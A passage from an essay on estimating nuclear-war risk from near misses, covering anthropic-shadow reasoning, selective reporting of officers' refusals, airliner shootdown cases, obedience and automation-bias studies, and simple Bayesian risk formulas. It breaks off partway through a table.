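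The same is true of survivorship bias. If David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, he learns nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack, because he could have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all of them had lived to 100, he would have good evidence for the diet. Thomas does not claim that either version matches our situation exactly. He starts from an ordinary coin and changes one thing at a time to find out which version is the better guide.

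Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. Each time it does, there is a known chance that his dog, Gemma, barks at the portrait on the coin. This time she stays quiet throughout. If she stays quiet after any one head with probability q, she stays quiet after k heads with probability q^k, which does not depend on the coin's bias. With eight heads in 20 tosses and q = 0.9, the probability of silence is 43% whether the coin is fair or heavily biased. Once Jacob has counted the heads, Gemma's silence gives him no further evidence about the bias.

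The next example is Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and studies volcanic eruptions on Earth. An eruption corresponds to a head, and a fatal eruption to a bark. The only new feature is that a fatal eruption changes how many people will ever live, which some theories of anthropic reasoning treat as important. Thomas replies that someone who knows the chance of an event should normally adopt that chance as her degree of belief. Otherwise, everyday reasoning about coins would depend on how many people came to exist as a result of each toss. He expects this step to be controversial.

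Finally there is Jack, who lives on Earth and reads the same geological record. Unlike Jill, he could not have discovered a fatal eruption in the Earth's past. But they both know how eruptions work, how many there have been, and that Jack and Jill both exist. The only relevant difference in their knowledge is that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". Given everything else they know, each of these is as likely if eruptions are common as if they are rare, so neither should affect the estimate. Jill had to read the record to learn that no eruption had been fatal. Jack could have been certain of this before reading it, but only because he had found out that he lived on Earth.

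In *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) similarly argues that the reasoning applies to any set of things that may or may not have been selected, not just observers.

### The other half of the 5.5 figure

In the 2010 model of the anthropic shadow, survivors underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5, which is puzzling if Jack can trust the record. That factor describes what survivors will see when the true risk is already known. A survivor who finds eruptions in 1 period in 11 might use the factor to reason backwards and conclude that the true chance is 50%.

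Thomas calls this base-rate neglect. A doctor makes the same mistake if she trusts a negative test and forgets that nearly all patients with those symptoms have the disease. In Jack's case, the neglected fact is that probably nobody would be alive if eruptions were that common.

To see how much this matters, suppose people survive one eruption in ten, as in the 2010 example, and the record covers 22 periods with two eruptions, neither fatal. We can then compare two possible values for the true chance of an eruption in each period, 1 in 2 and 1 in 11.

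| Evidence | Chance of an eruption that it favours | By a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 22 periods | 1 in 11 | about 79,000 |
| Exactly two eruptions, given that none was fatal | 1 in 2 | about 15 |
| Both together | 1 in 11 | about 5,200 |

The second row is the anthropic shadow, which is a real effect but only half of the calculation. The combined factor is exactly what Jack would get from two eruptions in 22 periods if eruptions never killed anyone. According to Thomas, long survival is in general evidence that potentially fatal events are rare, and given that survival, the observed frequency is evidence that they are more common than they look. These effects cancel out, so someone with a long record should believe the true rate is close to the observed one.

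The argument also covers events that nobody could survive. If every eruption were fatal, Jack would be certain to find none in his past, and he should still conclude that eruptions are rare. He is like someone who has watched a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row. Estimating the chance of heads at zero would probably be slightly too low, but this has nothing to do with observers.

Thomas makes the same criticism of Tegmark and Bostrom's estimate for disasters such as vacuum decay. Their method uses the date of the Earth's formation and gives an average of at least 2.5 billion years between such events, with 95% confidence. Thomas gets a stronger limit of 4.5 billion years just from the fact that none has reached us in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang.

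### When the danger of each event is unknown

Thomas assumes that Jack already knows how likely people are to survive an eruption and only wants to find out how often eruptions happen. With refusals, we mainly want to know how likely the safeguards are to hold when something challenges them, which corresponds to the chance of survival that Thomas assumes is already known.

His examples still help if we change what is unknown. Suppose Jacob has no idea how excitable Gemma is. Her silence after eight heads is still no evidence about the coin, but it is about 110 times more probable if she barks at one head in ten than if she barks at one in two, so he has learned a good deal about the dog. In the same way, people's survival of a challenge is evidence about how deadly such challenges are. The comparison between Jack and Jill holds here too, because Jill could draw that conclusion from the Earth's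 record and Jack has the same evidence.

But Jacob saw every toss, whereas nobody has a full list of nuclear challenges. We also don't know how many of the events on the existing lists would have led to war if a safeguard had failed. A long peace could mean that the safeguards were strong or that very little tested them, and we can't tell which from the peace alone. This is an ordinary problem of missing data, which Jill would have as well.

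### Two rules for reasoning about oneself

The Martian argument depends on a disputed claim about chance, so it is worth checking whether the two main theories of anthropic reasoning give a different answer. The self-sampling assumption is the rule that people should reason as if they were random members of their reference class. The self-indication assumption is the rule that they should count their own existence as evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers.

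The two rules differ most sharply over the "doomsday argument". Suppose humanity will total either a billion people or a trillion, and both seem equally likely. You then learn that you are the 45-millionth person born. Under the self-sampling assumption, you were 1,000 times more likely to have that place if the total is a billion, so you should expect humanity to end early. The self-indication assumption first favours the larger population by 1,000 to 1, because that population contains 1,000 times as many people you might have been. This cancels the effect of learning your place, so the odds remain even.

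A worked example from the online debate shows that, in a simple model of the Cold War, there is no anthropic shadow under either rule. The model has one inhabited planet, which is equally likely to have a high or a low level of nuclear risk, and equally likely to have a Cold War or not. A Cold War causes extinction with a probability of 99% if the risk is high and 10% if it is low. A billion people live before the time of the Cold War, and another billion live after it unless humanity has died out.

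| Kind of world | Starting probability | People who ever live |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, Cold War, extinction | 24.75% | 1 billion |
| High risk, Cold War, survival | 0.25% | 2 billion |
| Low risk, Cold War, extinction | 2.5% | 1 billion |
| Low risk, Cold War, survival | 22.5% | 2 billion |
| No Cold War | 50% | 2 billion |

Someone who knows she lives after a Cold War can rule out all but the second and fourth rows. In both, half of all people live after the war, so under the self-sampling assumption her position is not evidence for one row over the other. Their odds remain 22.5 to 0.25, or 90 to 1 in favour of low risk, and the probability of high risk falls from 50% to about 1.1%.

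The self-indication assumption starts from a different probability of high risk, about 44% before she knows anything about a Cold War, because worlds that end in extinction have fewer people. But it also gives final odds of 90 to 1, because the two worlds that remain possible have the same population. The rules give different answers only if the remaining worlds differ in population.

The self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption can give different answers when the danger continues. In an online discussion of Thomas's paper, a commenter called Trammell imagined a world that lasts at most three years, with an annual risk of extinction that is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10. Someone alive in the second year should put the probability of the higher risk at about 40% under the self-sampling assumption and about 36% under the self-indication assumption. Both are below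 the 50% she started with, so she should be reassured in either case. The gap comes from the doomsday argument, because she might have found herself in the third year and did not. If the world can last only two years, both assumptions give about 36%.

### The reference class that brings the shadow back

One can still defend the anthropic shadow by combining the self-sampling assumption with two others. The first is that there are many inhabited planets or parallel worlds, and the second is that the reference class is narrow.

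Suppose 100 planets like the one in the last example each have a Cold War, and either all of them have the high risk or all of them have the low risk. We should expect one to survive in the first case and 90 in the second. If the reference class includes everyone who ever lives on these planets, about 1 person in 101 lives after a Cold War in the first case and 90 in 190 in the second. Finding oneself after a Cold War then favours low risk by about 48 to 1, which is weaker than 90 to 1 but still strong.

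Now suppose the class contains only people who live after the danger. As long as at least one planet survives, a member of the class is certain to find themselves after the danger whether the risk was high or low, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the update disappears. This result depends on there being more than one planet. With only one, high risk would usually leave the class empty, so the existence of anyone in it would again favour low risk by 90 to 1.

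The best remaining defence of the anthropic shadow is that if 100 planets are all dangerous and only one survives, the people on it will wrongly conclude that the danger was low. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) notes that any ordinary statistical model allows for unlucky data that lead to a false conclusion. In anthropic problems, however, the alternative data may really exist, for example in the memories of people born elsewhere.

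But we should judge a rule by everyone who follows it, not just the people it misleads. If the dangerous and safe cases are equally likely, there are 90 planets with survivors in the safe case for every one in the dangerous case. If all these survivors take reassurance from their survival, most of them will be right.

Using the narrow class can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose a very large number of people play Russian roulette with one of two kinds of revolver. One kind has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing on each pull of the trigger, and the other has a 999 in 1,000 chance. A single coin toss decides which kind all the players receive. Each player pulls the trigger once, and survivors can then swap their revolver for the other kind before they pull again. If a survivor's reference class contains only survivors, she has no reason to think she is holding the safer revolver, so she should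 be willing to swap. But a player who always swaps has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of living through both rounds, while one who never swaps has about a 1 in 2 chance, so anyone choosing before the game would decide never to swap.

It is also hard to say who belongs in the reference class. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion of Thomas's paper, suggested that the class would have to change over time, so that it always contained the people alive at a given stage in the history of young civilisations. He called this "kind of a wild reference class to work with". He briefly searched the 2010 paper on the anthropic shadow and found no argument for such a class, or any mention of reference classes. Trammell agreed that nobody seemed to have argued for one. The blogger Scott Alexander, however, thought that anyone doing anthropics might just have to accept strange reference classes.

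If we accept that, we can get very different forecasts by changing the reference class. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, for example, a broader class makes the predicted future of that class look better, and the class could be widened from humans to all mammals and then to all animals. Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, argued in his earlier book on anthropic bias that scientific uses of such reasoning should not be sensitive to the choice of class, a standard the anthropic shadow argument does not meet.

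The defence also requires all the planets to share the same level of risk, and this condition is more damaging in the nuclear case. Finnveden pointed out that if the universe contains both dangerous and safe planets, the two sampling assumptions agree again. The narrow class doesn't help either. If half of the planets have the high risk and half have the low one, then 90 out of every 91 people living after the danger are on low-risk planets, so each of them has good reason to think her planet is low-risk. The rate of vacuum decay may well be the same everywhere, but we have no reason to expect officers on other planets to be as careful as ours.

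The only worlds that would clearly share our safeguards are ones that split off from our own history after 1945, with the same missiles and the same people on duty. The anthropic shadow therefore applies to the record of refusals only if such worlds exist and we exclude from the reference class everyone who died in them or lived before the danger. That is a lot to assume in order to reject a peaceful outcome as evidence.

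People still use the idea of an anthropic shadow. A commenter on akarlin's *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (2025) compared it to a claim that God has given us a psychic power that protects civilisation from extinction. The comparison is unfair to the 2010 paper, which warned that the danger may be greater than it looks. But it is a reasonable reply to anyone who expects our luck to continue because observers always find themselves alive, since selection could explain why we see a peaceful past without making a future war less likely.

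### Who would be left after a nuclear war

So far we have assumed that a failed safeguard would have left nobody to look back. *Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* warned against confusing a nuclear exchange with extinction. In a widely cited 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues modelled how soot from burning cities would block sunlight and reduce harvests and fish catches. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia, mostly from famine. Researchers disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, so the true numbers could be very different. But even the larger estimate leaves more than a billion people alive.

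Because those survivors would know that there had been a war, a peaceful history is informative again, even on the assumptions most favourable to the shadow. We can return to the 100 planets, counting only people who live after the danger. As before, a war happens on 99% of the planets if the risk is high and on 10% if it is low, but now it leaves some people alive. For simplicity, we assume that populations do not recover.

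| Share of people left by a war | Chance of finding no war in one's past, if the risk is high | The same, if the risk is low | Factor by which a peaceful past favours low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 1% | 50% | 99.9% | 2 |
| 5% | 17% | 99% | 6 |
| 25% | 4% | 97% | 25 |

The shadow is complete only in the first row. If a war leaves one person in twenty alive, most people in the high-risk case live after a war, so someone with a peaceful past has fairly good evidence that the risk was low. The last row is the closest to Xia and colleagues' estimate for a war between the United States and Russia. The factor in that row is 25, compared with 90 if we treat survival as ordinary evidence. It would be closer to 90 if the war were smaller and left more survivors, or if the population recovered at all afterwards.

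A defender can narrow the class further. One participant in the online debate proposed counting only people who think about anthropics. Most of them took up the subject after the Cold War, and a nuclear war would have destroyed many of the university cities where they work. That would move us back towards the first row. But it would also mean that, of two people who had read the same history books, the one who had heard of the anthropic shadow could learn less from the long peace.

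## How often people refuse when the other cases are counted

Selective reporting also distorts the record of refusals. It is a more ordinary problem than the anthropic shadow, and it occurs even if nobody dies. Journalists are likely to write about an officer who defies an alarm and turns out to be right, but if an officer goes along with a mistaken alarm and a colleague catches the error a minute later, the only record may be a line in a log.

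Some incidents contain both kinds of behaviour, but people remember B-59 for Arkhipov rather than Savitsky. Lists of near misses classify the alarm of 3 June 1980 as a computer fault, and nobody counts the duty controller who sent the bomber crews to their aircraft as having complied.

### How a case gets into the record

Suppose that people refused in half of 1,000 challenges and complied in the other half, and that the compliance never did harm because a later barrier stopped the error. If 90% of the refusals and 10% of the compliance cases reach the public record, it will contain 450 refusals and 50 compliance cases. The refusal rate in the record will then be 90%, when the true rate is 50%.

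The general rule is

recorded odds of refusal = true odds × (chance that a refusal is recorded / chance that compliance is recorded).

In the example, the true odds are 1 to 1 and the second factor is 9, so the recorded odds are 9 to 1. A reader who knew that factor could divide by it to get the true odds. But these figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

The correction can make a large difference. The analyst from the first section became 93% sure of strong safeguards after four successes. With these recording rates, refusals would make up 99.4% of recorded cases if r were 0.95 and 90% if it were 0.5, so each refusal she reads about has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Four of them bring her odds to about 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%.

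The way the famous cases became public suggests that the factor is well above 1. The Moscow Times (2017) reports that the Russian government kept Petrov's alarm secret until 1993 and that even his wife did not know what he had done. But Vasily Lata told the PIR Center that nobody ever issued a decree to classify or declassify the incident. In the looser climate of the 1990s, Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, simply decided that enough time had passed to talk about it. Even after that, Petrov's fame was uneven. He died in May 2017, and no news outlet reported it until September, after a German friend found out by accident.

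The story of Arkhipov and the torpedo reached a wide audience only in 2002, when a Russian journalist published Orlov's recollections and veterans of the crisis met in Havana for its fortieth anniversary. Arkhipov had given his cautious talk in 1997 and died the following year. Able Archer became public sooner. According to the National Security Archive, the first exposé appeared in the Sunday Telegraph in October 1988, five years after the exercise.

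Secrecy delays news of compliance too. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Soviet officials said they had not found its flight recorders. They had located the voice recorder that October, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Story on KAL Shootdown Unravels With Transcripts' Release* recounts, but the transcript came out only in 1992. When secrecy ends, some people have more reason to speak than others. A retired general can take pride in a subordinate who stayed calm under pressure, while an officer who passed on a false alarm that somebody else caught has little to gain from telling anyone.

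All this concerns compliance that did no harm. When an air defence crew acts on a mistake and kills hundreds of people, the mistake is much harder to hide, and investigators usually write a report.

### Crews that fired

On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's false alarm, the Soviet air defence forces in which he served shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from Alaska to Seoul. Its crew had not noticed that the autopilot was only holding a magnetic heading, and the aircraft drifted over Kamchatka and then Sakhalin. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reported in 1993 that Soviet command centre staff had assumed it was an RC-135, an American reconnaissance plane. They took a climb of 2,000 feet for an evasive manoeuvre, and nobody tried to contact the crew by radio. According to a finding reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents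 Archives, the staff did not make exhaustive efforts to identify the aircraft because it was about to leave Soviet airspace, although some doubt about its identity apparently remained.

The fighter pilot, Gennady Osipovich, first received an order to destroy the target, but his controllers withdrew it and told him to force the aircraft to land. In press interviews summarised by ICAO, he said he flashed his lights and fired more than 200 rounds as a warning, but had no tracer ammunition, which would have made the shots visible at night. He then received a second order to fire and obeyed it. All 269 people on board died.

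Osipovich later told South Korean television he had known he was firing at a commercial plane, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knew It Was KAL Jet, Soviet Pilot Tells TV*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revisiting Korean Airlines Flight 007* cites another interview, in which he described seeing two rows of windows. ICAO's team was unable to meet him, so these claims rest on what he told reporters years later. If they are true, it was his commanders who misidentified the plane, and he carried out their order even though what he saw gave him strong reason to question it.

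On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis radar and weapons system correctly showed the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. But one operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft still on the ground, and announced an Iranian F-14 fighter. An officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand in acknowledgment. In the last half minute before Rogers decided to fire, a crew member wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The missiles killed all 290 people on the airliner.

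Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Navy medical staff who advised him thought that stress had led a crew member to unconsciously distort the data to fit the story he expected, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone, but he found that Rogers had acted prudently on what his crew told him and that nobody was negligent.

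A nearby frigate, USS Sides, was watching the same aircraft while the other ship prepared to shoot. Her captain correctly judged it no threat and turned his attention elsewhere, and two of her crew recalled identifying it as a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. The case also shows that machines aren't to blame for every such error, since here people misread correct information from the machine.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews accepted their system's mistaken classifications and shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The system had classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It also found that the operating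 procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned in training to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but during the 30 days of the war Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

The operator's main job in such a setting was to doubt the screen, but the Army had not prepared him for that. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that the Army admitted in a briefing that officers had become worse at keeping track of all the aircraft around them because twelve years of training had focused on ballistic missiles. Britain's defence minister, quoted in The Register (2004), described the American troops as inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions". Even so, US Central Command concluded in a statement printed in Aviation Week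 that the crew that mistakenly hit the Tornado had fired in perceived self-defence and followed its procedures and rules of engagement.

In the most recent case the operator broke the rules. On 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops and kept its air defences on the highest alert for a reply. Four hours later a missile unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. Iran and Canada, which lost dozens of citizens, both investigated. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) accepts that the operator had probably misaligned his equipment by 105 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport would then have looked like something approaching from the direction of Iraq, and he took it for a cruise missile.

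According to Iran's report, the missile operator who shot down Flight PS752 tried to reach his coordination centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired 20 seconds later without the approval that procedure required. Canada's investigators found nothing to contradict this, but they also blamed his superiors. In their view, his commanders missed many chances to notice that the missile unit was misaligned, and senior officials should not have kept the airspace open beside missile units on high alert. The case resembles that of the Soviet submarine B-59, whose captain could not reach Moscow either. A rule that requires permission is a weak safeguard if someone who gets no answer feels free to go ahead.

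### Why these cases stay out of the comparison

Officials filed all these cases as accidents. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the loss of Flight 655 a "regrettable accident", and the Pentagon told Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure, according to a memorandum in the US Department of Defense file. Iran's investigators worked for an aircraft accident board. The Defense Science Board classed the Patriot shootdowns as fratricide. An online database of AI incidents, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists them as failures of the system, though it notes that a human approved one of the firings. These labels suit people who want to assign blame or repair equipment, but they separate the cases from Petrov's, even though every case bears on what a person does when a screen, an order or a frightened colleague wrongly calls for dangerous action.

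Adding the shootdowns to the list of refusals still does not give a reliable refusal rate, because the shootdowns have the opposite selection effect. The public record includes air defence crews that shot down the wrong aircraft, but almost none of the crews that decided not to fire.

On the night Flight 752 was shot down, four other airliners had already left the same airport after the missile unit reportedly moved to its final position, and nobody fired at them. If the unit was already operating, as the Canadian team thinks likely, they too would have appeared to come from the wrong direction. The operator may have consulted his commanders each time and they recognised the traffic, or he may have paid no attention. If each flight really tested the safeguards, they held four times out of five on a night remembered as a failure. There is similar uncertainty, on a larger scale, about how often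 Patriot crews refused to fire. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, but its public summary gives no count of the false classifications that crews noticed and rejected.

So the nuclear stories overstate how often people refuse, and the shootdowns understate it. The shootdowns do rule out the strongest reassuring view, that officers can be expected to recognize a mistaken cue because they are trained. To estimate a rate, someone has to decide beforehand whom to observe and then count every one of them.

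### Experiments that count everyone

Psychologists have counted both the people who refuse and those who comply since the early 1960s. In a study Stanley Milgram published in 1963, 40 men from the New Haven area thought they were helping with memory research. An experimenter told each of them to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time. The shocks were fake and the other man was an accomplice. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon after he stopped answering. Whenever the participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue. Fourteen men refused at some point, none of them before 300 volts, and 26 went all the way to 450.

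Later researchers found similar or lower refusal rates, though they stopped the procedure much earlier for ethical reasons. In Jerry Burger's 2009 study of Americans, 12 of 40 participants refused to go on after the victim first demanded to be let out. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues ran a version in Poland in 2017 with ten levels of shock, and 8 of 80 participants refused to press the last button.

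In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested how nurses responded to a mistaken order, which is closer to the false signal Petrov faced than to the cruel order Milgram's participants faced. A man the nurses had never met telephoned 22 of them on hospital wards, said he was a doctor, and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug. The label on the box gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital policy did not allow such orders by telephone. Twenty-one of the 22 set out to give the drug before an observer stopped them.

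Hofling also described the situation to other nurses and asked what they would do. Ten of 12 qualified nurses and all 21 students said they would not give the drug. This is a reason to distrust what people say they would do in an emergency, including officers who, looking back, are sure they would have recognised a false alarm.

Nurses do not always comply as often as they did in Hofling's study. Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with changes that made it more like ordinary hospital work. The drug was Valium, which the nurses knew well, the order came in the name of a doctor on the staff, and the nurses were free to talk to one another. This time 16 of 18 nurses (89%) did not go through with the overdose, compared with 5% in Hofling's study.

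The pressure in the studies above came from a person, but people can also defer to a computer. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) studied automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue when other evidence shows it is wrong. They had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges, and gave half of them a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid might not be. Six times, the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it about 65% of the time. Another six times, it failed to announce an event that the gauges plainly showed. Students with the aid caught 59% of these events, while students without it caught 97%.

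Professionals did no better. The year before, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues had put airline pilots in a simulator and shown them a false message that an engine was on fire, with none of the other signs of a fire. Every pilot who faced the message shut the engine down. The pilots had said in interviews that such a message would not be enough by itself to justify shutting down an engine. Many of them afterwards remembered other signs that had never been there, much as the crew of the Vincennes wrongly remembered an airliner diving at them.

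### Wrong advice from AI systems

Recent studies have used a chatbot or an image-recognition program instead of the cockpit aid. In three experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave 1,372 people reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer. Many participants could consult an AI assistant rigged to be right on some problems and confidently wrong on others. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer about 73% of the time.

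Experts sometimes resist bad advice better, but not reliably. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan, who all had some training in using AI, on six written cases. Half of the doctors saw ChatGPT's recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning. The other half saw recommendations without errors and scored 85%. The difference measures how much the bad advice lowered scores, not how many doctors rejected it.

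Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology specialists estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with an AI suggestion. The specialists abandoned an initially correct estimate for a wrong suggestion in only 7% of cases. This may be partly because they had already made their own judgement. Petrov had no chance to make one before the siren and the word "launch".

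The table gives the studies that measured refusal directly.

| Study | Who took part | What they had to refuse | How often they refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram, 1963 | 40 men | Orders to give shocks up to 450 volts | 35% |
| Hofling and colleagues, 1966 | 22 nurses | A stranger's telephone order for an overdose | 5% |
| Rank and Jacobson, 1977 | 18 nurses | An overdose of a familiar drug | 89% |
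| Skitka and colleagues, 1999 | 80 students, half with the aid | Recommendations that the gauges contradicted | 35% of occasions |
| Burger, 2009 | 40 adults | Orders to go on after the victim's first protest | 30% |
| Doliński and colleagues, 2017 | 80 adults | Orders to give all ten levels of shock | 10% |
| Shaw and Nave, 2026 | 1,372 adults in three experiments | Wrong answers from an AI assistant | 27% of occasions |

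In all but one row, fewer than half of the people refused. These are the only figures in the debate that don't depend on which stories survived. If r for a nuclear officer resembled them, it would be well below the 0.95 that the analyst calls "strong".

### Whether higher stakes make refusal likelier

The obvious objection is that none of these people thought they might be starting a nuclear war. A student who follows a faulty cockpit aid loses a few points. Even an officer who shoots down what he believes is an enemy aircraft expects to kill a handful of people to save his own crew. An officer who turns a launch key expects to help kill millions, and perhaps the horror of that makes people stop and think in a way no experiment could reproduce.

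There is some support for this. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) reanalysed notes by one of Milgram's assistants, who had compared participants who fully believed the shocks were real with those who had doubts. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, the believers stopped at lower voltages on average, so Milgram's famous figure may exaggerate how obedient people are when they are certain they are doing harm. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, combining immediate feedback with a small payment for correct answers raised the share of wrong AI answers that people successfully overrode by about 19 percentage points. Reid Pauly (2018) studied American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and officers who played them were usually reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

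Other evidence suggests that high stakes don't always make people hold back. Airline pilots know the danger of shutting down a good engine, and some have still done it. The officers behind the shooting down of Flight 007 still had doubts, and their decision killed hundreds of people. A nuclear alarm also leaves people very little time to decide. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people given 30 seconds for each problem became about 12 points less likely to correct a wrong answer. In a virtual-reality exercise built by Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, participants play an American president who learns of an incoming missile attack and has a few minutes to respond. In the early results, most chose to retaliate. They knew it was a simulation, so this too is weak evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the thought of nuclear war is enough to make people hold back.

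Armed services also try to keep people who might refuse off launch crews. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. Launch crews are selected in a way that favours people who will carry out a valid order, whereas a laboratory sample contains whoever answered the advertisement. This selection probably lowers r for orders, but it matters less for officers like Petrov, whose job was to assess a warning.

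The objection also relies on the assumption that only one of the two possible mistakes would be grave. That is nearly true for someone deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon first, as on B-59, because waiting a few minutes does little harm compared with starting a war by mistake. It is much less true for someone who has to say whether an attack is real. If Petrov had called a real attack false, his superiors would have lost minutes they could not get back, and he knew it. Rogers was in a similar position in the Gulf, where an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on USS Stark the year before. For people in that position, higher stakes make both mistakes more frightening, and there is no good reason to expect that fear to favour restraint.

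## What a run of near misses says in numbers

When a pilot turns away just in time to avoid another aircraft, the airline learns that collisions are a real danger and that its pilots can avoid them. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991), a study of how organisations learn from very few events, treats a near miss as evidence of both danger and resilience. It isn't obvious which lesson should count for more.

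*Less Hollywood, more car crash*, an article from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, treats it as reassuring that "cool heads tend to prevail", but adds that there have been too many nuclear near misses for even a small risk of escalation to be acceptable. According to Toton and Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*, a B-52 crew made a navigational error over Alaska in August 1962 and flew about 1,300 miles on the wrong course with at least three thermonuclear weapons aboard. The bomber was within 300 miles of Soviet airspace when a ground controller noticed and radioed a correction. Toton and Scouras point out that nobody has assessed how likely such incidents were to end in nuclear escalation.

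Simple probability shows when a near miss should alarm us and when it should reassure us. Let λ be the challenge rate, the average number of challenges a year. Here r is the chance that the safeguards as a whole hold when challenged, so a failure means a nuclear war. The figures below are illustrations. They depend on a prior, which is what the analyst believed before looking at the record, and they assume that challenges are independent.

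### Years without a war

The simplest method counts years without a war and ignores near misses. Sandberg gets his estimate of 1.4% a year from a uniform prior, which treats every annual risk between 0 and 100% as equally likely. The average estimate after T years without a war is 1 / (T + 2), which is 1 in 72 for 70 years. The 90% interval runs from 0.07% to 4.1%, a nearly 60-fold range.

Sandberg doesn't count 1945 as a war year. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) gives good reasons for treating it separately. Nuclear weapons were invented during World War II, and only one country had them.

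The uniform prior is a strange place to start, because it implies a 50% chance of nuclear war in the first year. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to risks close to 0 and 100%, and it cuts the estimate to 0.7%. The record is so short that the choice of prior still matters. If the annual risk had been 10%, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war, from 1945 to 2026, would have been about 1 in 5,000, so we can be fairly sure that the average risk was lower than that. But the chance would have been 44% at an annual risk of 1% and 92% at 0.1%, so the record favours the lower of these two risks by a factor of only about two.

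How much someone should update also depends on how sure they were beforehand. Someone who began with a firm estimate would hardly change it. The blogger Dynomight argues that people should start out very uncertain about the risk of nuclear war, because geopolitics is so hard to predict, and that the 62 years without one since 1962 should therefore lower their estimates modestly.

### Counting only the times the safeguards held

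Now suppose the analyst ignores the calendar and looks only at challenges. She starts with a uniform prior on r and learns that the safeguards held n times out of n. The probability that they will hold the next m times is then

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

If safeguards have held in all eight past challenges, the probability that they will hold in the next one is 9/10, or 90%. The probability that they will hold in all of the next eight is 9/17, or about 53%. Both figures come from the same evidence, so a writer can make the record sound excellent or poor by choosing which one to report.

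A longer record does not remove this problem. After 100 holds, the chance of getting through the next challenge is about 99%, but the chance of another 100 holds in a row is just above 50%. Under this prior, the odds of repeating a perfect record in full are never much better than even. This matters for nuclear weapons because states intend to keep them for a long time, and the safeguards must hold in every challenge over that time.

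### Combining the years and the near misses

Neither method gives the annual risk of a failure, which is λ × (1 − r), while also using the near misses. For that, the analyst needs the probability of the whole record. If challenges arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, the probability of exactly n holds and no failures in T years is

e^(−λT) × (λrT)^n / n!

She keeps the uniform prior on r. For λ she uses an exponential prior with a mean of 1, which makes low challenge rates more likely than high ones and expects one challenge a year on average. Her estimate of λ is then (n + 1) / (1 + T), and her estimate of the chance that a challenge leads to failure is 1 / (n + 2). Multiplying them gives the expected number of failures a year:

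(n + 1) / ((n + 2) × (1 + T)).

For 81 years without a failure, the results are as follows.

| Near misses on record | Estimated challenges a year | Chance that a challenge leads to failure | Expected failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 50% | 0.6% |
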